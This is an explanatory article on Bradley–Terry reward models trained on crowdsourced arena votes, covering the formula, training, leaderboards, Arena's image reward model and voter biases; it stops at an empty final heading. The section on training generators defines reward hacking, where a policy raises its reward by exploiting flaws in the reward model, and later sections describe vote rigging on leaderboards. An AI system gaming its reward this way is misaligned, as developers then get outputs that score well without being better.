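# Bradley–Terry reward models trained on crowdsourced votes: what they measure and what they miss

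## What is a Bradley–Terry reward model?

A Bradley–Terry reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and one output, such as an image or a chatbot's answer, and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the output. Developers train the network on records of people choosing between two outputs, and use its scores to train the systems that generate images and text. The name comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that converts choices between pairs into scores.

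### From one vote to a comparison

Suppose a user asks an image site for "a red bicycle against a blue door, no people". The site returns two pictures and the user clicks the one they prefer. That click is a pairwise vote, one person's choice between two outputs for the same prompt. Some sites also accept a tie.

An arena is a public site that collects such votes from any visitor. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own questions, two anonymous models answer, and the site shows the models' names only after the vote, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), promised other researchers a set of 100,000 votes. The company behind the site later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena. It also runs a leaderboard for image generators.

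The site stores which picture won, but not why the voter chose it. The winning picture may have had better light, or the losing one may have had a green door. A green door is a failure of faithfulness, which is how much of what the prompt asks for is present and correct in the output. A passer-by on the pavement would break a constraint, which is a limit that the prompt sets on the output (here, "no people").

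Asking users to compare two items can give more accurate data than asking them to score each one out of 100, even though a score can carry more information than a comparison, which gives only one bit. Some raters score more generously than others, and the same rater's standards drift over an afternoon. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two methods on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. Its error rate was 17% for distances between cities, against 46% for the converted numbers, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles.

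Two of the tasks had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement between people. These tasks are the closest to a vote on pictures, and comparing had a smaller advantage over scoring on them. Error was 22% for comparing and 27% for scoring when people judged how relevant an image was to a search, and 29% and 31% when they rated advertising taglines. Speed is the stronger argument for comparing in such cases. The median person finished the image task in 105 seconds when comparing and 185 when scoring. Each comparison carries so little information that the method needs many of them, which a busy arena can provide.

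### The formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item one score, s, and sets the chance that item A beats item B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, written σ(s_A − s_B). Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals A's score minus B's.

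*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older, equivalent form of the model, which gives each item a positive "strength". A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating an item of strength 1. The score s is the logarithm of the strength. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry advised taking logarithms before comparing items.

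In a Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the whole formula can be derived from this rule alone. The rule also prevents the model from representing circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

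The idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a way to build a scale of excellence for things whose quality can't be measured directly, such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings. A judge's impression of a specimen varies from one look to the next, so the better of two specimens wins most comparisons but not all, and the share it wins shows how far apart they are on the scale. Thurstone described this variation with the normal curve.

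The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the logistic version at almost the same time, while trying to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the paper then went almost unnoticed (later authors disagree on whether to date it 1928 or 1929). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it was named after them. The choice between Thurstone's curve and the logistic one usually matters little because, as Hamilton and colleagues point out, the two usually fit data similarly.

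### A score for a model and a score for an output

AI developers apply the formula to two kinds of item, and readers often confuse the results.

On a leaderboard, the items are whole AI models, and each vote is a match between the two models that produced the outputs. The operators fit the formula to all the votes by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model's Arena score is its rating from this fit. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the switch to Bradley–Terry. The reason, according to *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, is that running updates can depend on the order in which the votes arrive, while a single fit to all the votes does not.

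Chatbot Arena data is plentiful. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model.

For a reward model, the items are single outputs, such as images, and there seem to be far too few votes to estimate a separate score for each. An image is typically compared with only one other image, once, so N images yield about N/2 votes. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons, even in theory. A list of scores would also be of little use, because a developer wants to score images that do not exist yet.

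The solution is to compute each output's score from its content instead of treating the output as a separate player. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts rating a new team from its line-up before it has played. Statisticians were using this approach with simple linear formulas by 1973. A reward model uses a neural network, r(prompt, output), with the same weights for every output, so each vote on one bicycle picture also changes how the network scores other bicycle pictures.

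Arena's own image reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, an existing model that handles both text and images, with just one added linear layer that outputs a single number. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 image generators, as they describe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The trained model can score an image without a rival to compare it with, a property that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls "pointwise". It also receives no information about which generator made the image, so an image can get a low reward even if its generator has a high Arena score, or the reverse.

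An AI judge, by contrast, is a general language or vision-language model that a developer asks to say which of two outputs is better, or to answer questions about one. Developers can use such a judge to compute a checklist reward, which doesn't use arena votes. The reward is the share of prompt-specific yes/no questions that the judge answers "yes" for an output. For the bicycle prompt, the questions might be whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, whether the door is blue and whether the scene is free of people. A picture that fails only on the door would score 0.75.

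### How a vote trains the network

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on each vote. The standard choice, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives from the Bradley–Terry formula, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

with the natural logarithm. Inside the brackets is the reward of the output that the voter chose minus the reward of the one the voter passed over. The logistic function turns that gap into the probability that the network gave to the vote that actually happened, and the minus sign and logarithm turn a high probability into a small loss.

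If two bicycle pictures have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the network predicts that the first picture wins 69% of the time. If the voter chooses the first picture, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the voter chooses the second, the gap changes sign, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. After each batch of votes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which raises the chosen picture's reward relative to the rejected one's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude equal to the probability the network gave to the opposite result, which is 0.31 if the voter chooses the first picture and 0.69 if the voter chooses the second.

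A network can learn from bare choices how large the gap between two scores should be, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of votes matches the true share. Suppose 69% of people prefer the first picture. A gap of 0.8 predicts that share and gives an average loss of 0.62 per vote. Scoring the two pictures equally gives 0.69. A gap of 2 predicts that the first picture wins 88% of the time and gives 0.75, so too much confidence here produces a higher loss than equal scores do. Most pairs in the data have a single vote, so the network has to learn the shares by pooling pairs that resemble each other.

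### What the number means

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If we add 5 to the rewards of both bicycle pictures, they become 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8, so the predicted win probability is still 69% and the loss on every vote is unchanged. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. As Zhao shows, if r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt and y the output, then c(x) cancels whenever both outputs answer the same prompt.

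So a reward has no absolute meaning. The votes do not determine a zero point or a score above which a picture counts as good, and the winner of a vote may be only the less bad of two failures. The votes also do not determine how pictures made for different prompts compare. If a bicycle picture scores 1.2 and a portrait made for another prompt scores 0.3, the bicycle picture is not necessarily better, because no voter compared the two.

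Leaderboard scores can also be shifted without changing the model's predictions, but only by one constant for the entire table, because chains of matches connect all the models. Operators set this constant by convention. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of almost 1.8 million arena battles, sets an old version of GPT-4 at 1000. *RSI Arena* (2026) sets the average model at 1000.

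Leaderboards also rescale the scores to look like chess ratings. Arpad Elo's system, which American chess players adopted in the early 1960s, rests on the formula Zermelo had published. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of an item's strength, plus a constant. The expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap is the difference between the two ratings.

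| Gap in Elo-style points | Same gap in Bradley–Terry score units | Expected share of votes for the higher item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. Some leaderboards estimate the effect of an answer's style separately. On those, the 64% figure applies when the two answers do not differ in style, as *RSI Arena* specifies.

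Four-digit ratings make modest differences in win rate look large. On the image leaderboard of September 4, 2026, which Ban and colleagues reproduce in part, nano-banana-2 was rated 1261 and the openly available FLUX.2-dev about 1133. That 128-point gap means nano-banana-2 should win about 68% of head-to-head votes between the two.

### Using the score to train a generator

The policy is the generating model that developers train to earn a higher reward. In each round, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhao credits Christiano and colleagues (2017) with developing the approach for tasks where writing a reward by hand is difficult, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with popularising it for language models that follow instructions. Their method first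 fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then optimises it for human preferences, usually with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the fine-tuned starting point. For images, Ban and colleagues use 48 prompts per step with FLUX.2-dev and generate 24 pictures for each prompt. They subtract the prompt's average reward from each picture's reward, which also removes the arbitrary constant described above.

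Preference-only training means training a policy only on the reward model's score. When Ban and colleagues tried this on FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. This is overoptimisation, or training past the point where a higher reward still means a better output. Reward hacking is a narrower term for a policy raising its reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of producing better outputs.

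## How do arena votes become a reward model, and how well does it predict people's choices?

### Who votes, and on what

An arena's votes come from volunteers. Arena's *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among them. Visitors can vote as often as they like. They can also compare two named models of their choice, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

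The prompts reflect what visitors want. When Arena sorted the prompts from its image site into seven categories, about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic scenes and about 10% for 3D models and renders. The categories overlap, since a logo may also need readable text. Rankings differ between categories. In January 2026, the generator Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. A reward model trained on the pooled votes gets far more evidence about photorealistic or cinematic scenes than about 3D models and renders.

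Some prompts on Arena's image site cannot produce a vote that helps show which image generator is better. People have asked for a one-page résumé in plain text, described a video with a slow zoom, or pasted in a joke about stablecoins. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began using a language model on February 9, 2026 to find and discard such prompts, which make up about 15% of the total. When Arena recomputed the ratings without them, strong models rose and weak ones fell, because votes on these prompts had been pulling every model's rating towards the middle.

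### How the site draws pairs

The site chooses which two models answer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles to involve only public ones. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments for the user's experience. Equal chances are a recent change. Under the policy LMArena published in September 2025, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty about that score.

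Arena also collects votes from people who came only to chat. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May 12, 2026 these votes have counted. They brought in longer and harder prompts, along with two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected both in its text, vision, search and document rankings by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

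log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + (effect of position) + (effect of shared company).

The fit estimates the two biases together with the models' ratings, so the biases no longer distort the ratings. This works only because Arena had noticed the biases and could record whether each one applied to each vote.

### Ties, double rejections and careless voters

On the text site, a voter can choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed, and voters chose "both are bad" in 17% of them.

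The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a double rejection. A developer can drop such votes or treat them as ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the training loss for that pair becomes

loss = −½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap),

which is lowest when the gap is zero. Two excellent pictures and two terrible ones then teach the network the same thing, which is that the pair deserve equal scores. Arena acknowledges this ambiguity in its account of its own reward models and argues that developers should model ties explicitly. Ban and colleagues do not report how they handled ties in the image reward model.

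Voters also became harder to please. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. New voters were harsher than earlier newcomers, and people who kept voting grew harsher over time. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring for reward models because they learn from who won, so old votes still show which answer people prefer. However, the reward model's score doesn't reflect the rise in voters' standards.

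That result concerns fixed pairs of models, and people's preferences can still change in other ways. Arena considers changing preferences one of its main difficulties and tries to balance its many older votes against recent ones.

Arena has added several filters for careless or repetitive voting. In July 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced stronger checks for duplicated prompts and for conversations that reveal a model's identity. In September 2025 the company began removing voters with statistically anomalous patterns, whose choices seemed arbitrary. In January 2026 it extended de-duplication to the image site and reported that a wider overhaul of its filters had barely changed the rankings. These filters can catch someone who clicks at random, but they are much less likely to catch someone who sincerely picks the prettier picture without checking it against the prompt.

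### Rigged votes

Anonymity protects the vote only if voters can't tell which model produced which output. *When Anonymity Breaks* tests whether image generators can be identified from their pictures. The study used 150,000 pictures from 22 generators and 280 prompts, and converted each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures had similar numbers. Each generator's pictures formed a separate cluster, so an attacker could identify the generator behind a new picture with high accuracy by finding the nearest cluster centre.

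*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes the corresponding risk for chatbots, that an attacker can vote to change a particular model's rank instead of voting on quality. The simplest attack, voting only in battles that include the target model, is slow because a site with more than 190 models shows any one of them in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a faster method. Because the ratings are linked, a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, so the attacker can use every battle. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

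A reward model is harder to manipulate with rigged votes than a leaderboard is. Neighbours on a leaderboard may be only a few points apart, so a small number of rigged votes can swap them. A reward model keeps no rating for any generator, and a thousand rigged votes among 5 million would make up only 0.02% of its training data.

### Uneven sampling and private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Arena's policies favoured large companies. The study drew on about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

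Its main criticism is of private testing, which let a developer enter several unnamed versions of a model, look at their scores and publish only the best. Meta had 27 versions under test shortly before it released Llama 4. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of 27 will probably belong to a version that was both good and lucky. To show the effect, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

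The second complaint was that models appeared in battles at unequal rates. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, appeared in more than 3.3%. Google received an estimated 19% of all the data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. More battles give a developer more real prompts to train on. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

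Arena disputed much of this. It replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an AI judge, so the training result did not show a gain on the arena itself.

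The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage from private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores, which determines the size of the gain. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

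Arena is right that chance could explain the 17-point gap between the two identical copies, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer who can choose between scores benefits from such chance differences. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the higher of two identical entries will on average be about 6 points too high. New votes after release correct the error, but readers have to wait for them. Since September 2025 Arena has labelled such scores "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also began a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July.

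Private testing can also make the model on the leaderboard differ from the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Selective publication and uneven sampling affect a leaderboard more than a reward model. Selective publication changes which rating the public sees, but the votes are still honest choices between two outputs. Uneven sampling also affects the reward model, because more of its training examples come from the generators that appear most often. Arena reweights the votes when it fits its leaderboard so that ratings do not depend on how often each generator appears, but reweighting cannot supply examples that the site never collected.

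### Inside Arena's image reward model

For the image reward model, Ban and colleagues took votes cast between April 16, 2025 and June 7, 2026, then removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. About 5 million votes remained.

Each vote becomes two training examples, one for each picture, with the same fixed instruction and prompt. Qwen3.6-27B processes each example and, at a special marker placed after the picture, produces a long list of numbers that represents everything before the marker. The added linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results to give the reward. The difference between the two pictures' rewards then goes into the Bradley–Terry loss.

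Training makes one pass over the data in batches of 1,024 votes, for a total of roughly 5,000 updates. A single pass suits this kind of data because a large network trained repeatedly on the same votes could memorise which response won instead of learning why.

The researchers also shift the brightness, contrast and saturation of every training picture by up to 5% and the hue by up to 2.5%, and add faint random noise to the pixels. They do this to keep the reward from depending on low-level image statistics. For example, if a generator produces slightly more saturated pictures than its rivals and wins more often for other reasons, the network could learn to reward saturation without these alterations.

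The alterations are too small to hide a generator's general style. If each generator's pictures form recognisable clusters, a network could learn which styles tend to win and score new pictures partly by style. That shortcut would help it predict votes between a strong generator and a weak one, but not between two pictures from the same generator, which is the comparison that matters when a developer trains a policy. Ban and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy on votes held back from training, so their paper does not show how much the model's predictions depend on this shortcut.

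### How it compares with earlier models

PickScore and ImageReward, both from 2023, and HPSv3, from 2025, are earlier reward models for images that appear often in the same research. They differ in size and in who supplied the comparisons.

| Reward model | Comparisons used for training | Who compared the images | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | about 137,000 | recruited expert annotators | BLIP |
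| PickScore | about 584,000 | public users of a free web app | CLIP-H |
| HPSv3 | about 1.17 million | mainly recruited annotators | Qwen2-VL |
| Arena's model | about 5 million | public users of the arena | Qwen3.6-27B |

PickScore is the model most similar to Arena's. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the app that collected its training data, which gave people free images in return for their choices. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing picture with a new one, and the user chose again. Users had to log in with a Google or Discord account, and the researchers banned those who judged implausibly fast. The training data came from 4,375 people and 37,523 prompts.

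PickScore's backbone is much simpler than Arena's. CLIP-H separately turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers, and the reward is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries, then add) times a learned constant. Training took less than an hour on eight processors. A tie counts as half a win for each picture, and each vote gets less weight if its prompt has many votes, so that a few popular prompts do not dominate.

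An arena user who types "a red bicycle against a blue door" has a picture in mind that the prompt may only partly describe, while a recruited annotator knows only the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues argue that this makes the user's own choice the better standard. But a developer can tell annotators what to check and pay them to check it carefully, whereas arena voters get neither instructions nor payment.

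### How often does a reward model predict a single vote?

PickScore correctly predicts people's choices about 70% of the time. This figure comes from a test on 500 votes for prompts that were not in its training data. A prediction earned half a point when the user's vote or the model's prediction, but not both, was a tie.

| Predictor | Score on PickScore's test votes |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
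| Human experts | 68.0% |
| HPS (an ancestor of HPSv3) | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H before training on votes | 60.8% |
| Random guessing | 56.8% |

PickScore had an advantage over HPS and ImageReward because its training votes came from the same app as the test. The "experts", who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, did worse than the reward model even though they presumably had all the information it had. The researchers attribute this to the experts not knowing what the user had wanted.

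A model can also predict votes better than a person does without being a better judge of pictures, because it can predict the majority's choice while the person answers by personal taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two bicycle pictures. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match 70% of individual votes. A randomly chosen person who answers by personal taste will match another randomly chosen voter only 58% of the time, since they agree only when both prefer the first picture or both prefer the second (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

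The same example shows why no reward model can reach 100% accuracy. If 30% of voters disagree with the majority, a predictor that sees only the prompt and the pictures must get at least 30% of the votes wrong. If two randomly chosen voters agree on a fraction a of comparisons, the best possible accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. For a = 73%, it is 73% if voters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if the majority is the same size on every pair.

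Most figures for agreement on arena data come from text. In 2024, *Chatbot Arena* compared users' votes with experts' judgments on a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Experts agreed with users 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the difference to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with users 76% of the time.

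Those battles were probably easier than today's because one model was clearly stronger. When two leading models compete, their answers are closer in quality and people have more room to disagree. Arena similarly says that prompts in its data are often hard and neither answer is better in every respect. It reports that its text reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The announcement does not include the underlying rates or specify whether the 8–10% means percentage points. If a judge were right 65% of the time, the reward model could be right 70% to 75% of the time.

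Arena trained an image reward model on more than 3 million pairs and tested it on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark from Meta that measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the output people preferred in a pair. Arena reports that its model scored over 9 points higher than the next best model in the comparison. The comparison included HPSv3 and PickScore, and all the models in it were pointwise, meaning they score one image at a time.

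A general AI judge that looks at both outputs might do better than the older pointwise models, but Arena's comparison doesn't include such judges. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model averaged 64.6% across the benchmark's four tasks when comparing outputs directly. A pointwise reward model built on the same network, without any human votes, averaged 59.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, and even capable systems are still wrong on a large share of pairs.

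Two reward models can be similarly accurate but have learned different preferences. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a reward model on different halves of one dataset. The two reached similar accuracy on a related benchmark, but their scores for detecting descriptions of things not in an image differed by 6.4 points.

### From single votes to a leaderboard

A predictor that misses so many individual votes may seem too weak to be useful. Arena nevertheless uses its reward models to rank new AI models before people have voted on them. It introduced this system, AutoEval, in July 2026. Arena describes four steps for each model that it wants to rate:

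1. Sample real prompts from the live site, each with an answer that another model has already given.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and convert the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.69 of a win for one answer and 0.31 for the other.
4. Combine these artificial votes with the human votes on all the other models, and fit the leaderboard as usual.

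The process takes under an hour. Arena labels the scores as AutoEval results and updates them once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the order from human votes, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A list with both excellent and mediocre models is easy to put roughly in order, so choosing the better of two similar models is a harder test. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval chose correctly over 90% of the time when the real gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. Below 5 points, human votes could not separate the models either.

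All these figures come from Arena, which according to its *FAQ* supports itself by selling evaluations to AI labs, businesses and developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic ratings work. Outsiders can partly check whether they do, because human scores for the same models eventually appear on the public leaderboard. For images, the announcement reports the benchmark result but no comparable test of AutoEval's rankings.

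### Why a weak predictor can still rank models

A gap of 10 points means that the better model wins only 51.4% of votes. A reward model that often misjudges single votes can still detect such a small advantage because a ranking depends on the average of thousands of comparisons, where random mistakes largely cancel out.

Take a model that wins 52% of votes against a rival. On the Elo-style scale this is a gap of

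400 × log₁₀(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 14 points.

For two closely matched models, the standard error of the observed win rate after n votes is about √(0.25 / n). After 2,500 votes, the standard error is one percentage point, so a model with a true win rate of 52% is two standard errors above 50% and will come out ahead about 98% of the time. After 100 votes, the standard error is five points, and the same model will come out ahead only about two times in three.

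Now replace each human vote with a prediction that is wrong 30% of the time, purely at random. The better model's expected win rate becomes

0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 50.8%.

The advantage has shrunk from 2 points to 0.8, but it still favours the right model. To be as sure as before, Arena would need about 15,600 comparisons instead of 2,500. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but a computer can produce them quickly. Random errors shrink every gap in the same way, so they compress the leaderboard without changing its order. Meaningless prompts had a similar effect on Arena's image site, and the ratings spread out again once Arena removed the prompts.

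Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one side. Suppose generator B gives every picture a warm glow, and the reward model adds 0.1 too much for warm light. People prefer generator A in 52% of votes, which corresponds to a true gap of 0.08 in A's favour. The error puts B ahead by 0.02, so the reward model predicts that A will win 49.5% of the time. More comparisons make this wrong ranking more certain. After 2,500, either generator could still come out ahead, but after a million the standard error is only 0.05 percentage points and B almost certainly comes out ahead.

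A bias that raises both pictures' rewards equally cancels out in the comparison. A bias does harm when it is tied to something that one generator does more than another. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two rewards is hard to notice in single votes, because it changes the predicted probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it shifts a leaderboard score by 17 points.

Arena's test on later models is some evidence against a large bias in the reward model that human voters do not share. Such a bias would have pushed some models' AutoEval scores away from their human scores, but most fell within the margins of error of the live scores. The test cannot detect a bias that voters do share, because the human scores contain it too. It is also poor at detecting errors that vary from picture to picture and cancel out over a model's whole output. Those errors matter when a developer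 uses the reward to train a generator, because training favours the individual pictures that the reward model overrates.

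## What do voters reward?

Votes do not record reasons, so researchers have asked people to judge separate qualities of the same pictures and compared those judgements with their overall choices.

### Qualities that go with a winning picture

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, showed pairs of pictures from 14 open image generators to more than 40 AI researchers. For each pair, one rater used a five-step scale to say which picture was better overall and which was better on six attributes:

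- aesthetics
- artifacts, or visible glitches
- anatomy
- style
- composition, which here means whether objects are where the prompt placed them
- object adherence, or whether the requested objects are there at all

The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, which the researchers suggest may be relatively unimportant to people. But if both generators usually draw the requested objects, object adherence will seldom decide the choice, even for raters who care about it. Composition, which also depends on the prompt, did correlate with the overall rating, so people were not judging looks alone.

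The same person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a rater who liked a picture may have rated it higher on everything. That would inflate the correlations, probably more for subjective attributes such as aesthetics than for objects, which a rater can look for. The choice of raters seems to be a smaller problem. Their ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those of college students, depending on the attribute, and their ranking of the generators was close to that of ImgSys, a public image arena.

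The researchers gave the same pairs to AI judges. PickScore, the small reward model trained on app users' choices, had a correlation of 0.50 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude also combined the attributes differently from people. Claude's overall rating closely followed its rating for object adherence, while GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were only weakly related to each other. Both models agreed with people most on object adherence. They date from 2024, and newer judges may weigh the attributes differently.

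### What a preference score adds to a checklist

A developer could try to replace votes with an AI judge that answers a checklist of questions about beauty. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arena-T2I Hard* by training two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both versions used a checklist to reward faithfulness. One also used PickScore as a reward, and the other used about 11 questions per prompt on aesthetic quality. An AI judge compared the two on 1,000 new prompts, and the version with aesthetic questions did 1.7 points worse. Its training also took roughly ten times as much computation.

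The 1.7-point difference is weak evidence that votes capture taste better than questions do, since the sampling error on 1,000 prompts is about 1.6 points. The two versions also weighted aesthetics differently. The PickScore version gave aesthetics and faithfulness equal weight, while the other pooled all its questions, only about a third of which were about aesthetics.

The difference in resources needed is much clearer. A small reward model did at least as well as a long list of questions, and nobody had to define what makes a picture attractive. People can often recognise a good picture without being able to write down what makes it good, and voting requires only recognition. Ban and colleagues similarly describe Arena's much larger image reward model as capturing visual quality, composition and aesthetics, but add that it does not explicitly check whether the picture follows the prompt.

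### Attractive faces

Part of a picture's appeal comes from its subject. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, which kept image quality roughly constant. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to rank image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

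To see how much this could matter on a leaderboard, the researchers used the rankings to simulate matches between real and AI-generated faces. With AI faces that participants found much more attractive (68 against 34 on average), the AI side finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to about 67% of votes. With real faces that were somewhat more attractive (64 against 54), the real side led by 12 points. The 124-point lead is close to a worst case because the researchers picked the faces for attractiveness. Two generators on an arena are unlikely to differ that much, and many prompts there do not ask for a face.

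Reward models trained on human comparisons show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as a pointed nose or heavy make-up, one at a time in 100 portraits. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the reward in four of the five preference models they tested. The exception was ImageReward, whose annotators had been told to judge the match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. That fits the finding about instructions, although ImageReward differs from the other models in other ways.

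The correlation is weaker in pictures that were not edited to isolate attractiveness. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across portraits from five generators, scored with the prompts that produced them, depending on the generator and the reward model. The lowest values mostly came from a version of FLUX.2, one of the newer generators.

Other preferences in these models are harder to defend as taste. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender presentation and found that each reward model consistently favoured certain groups. ImageReward and HPS generally gave White subjects the highest scores. The bias could come from the voters, the prompts or the generators that made the training images.

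### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

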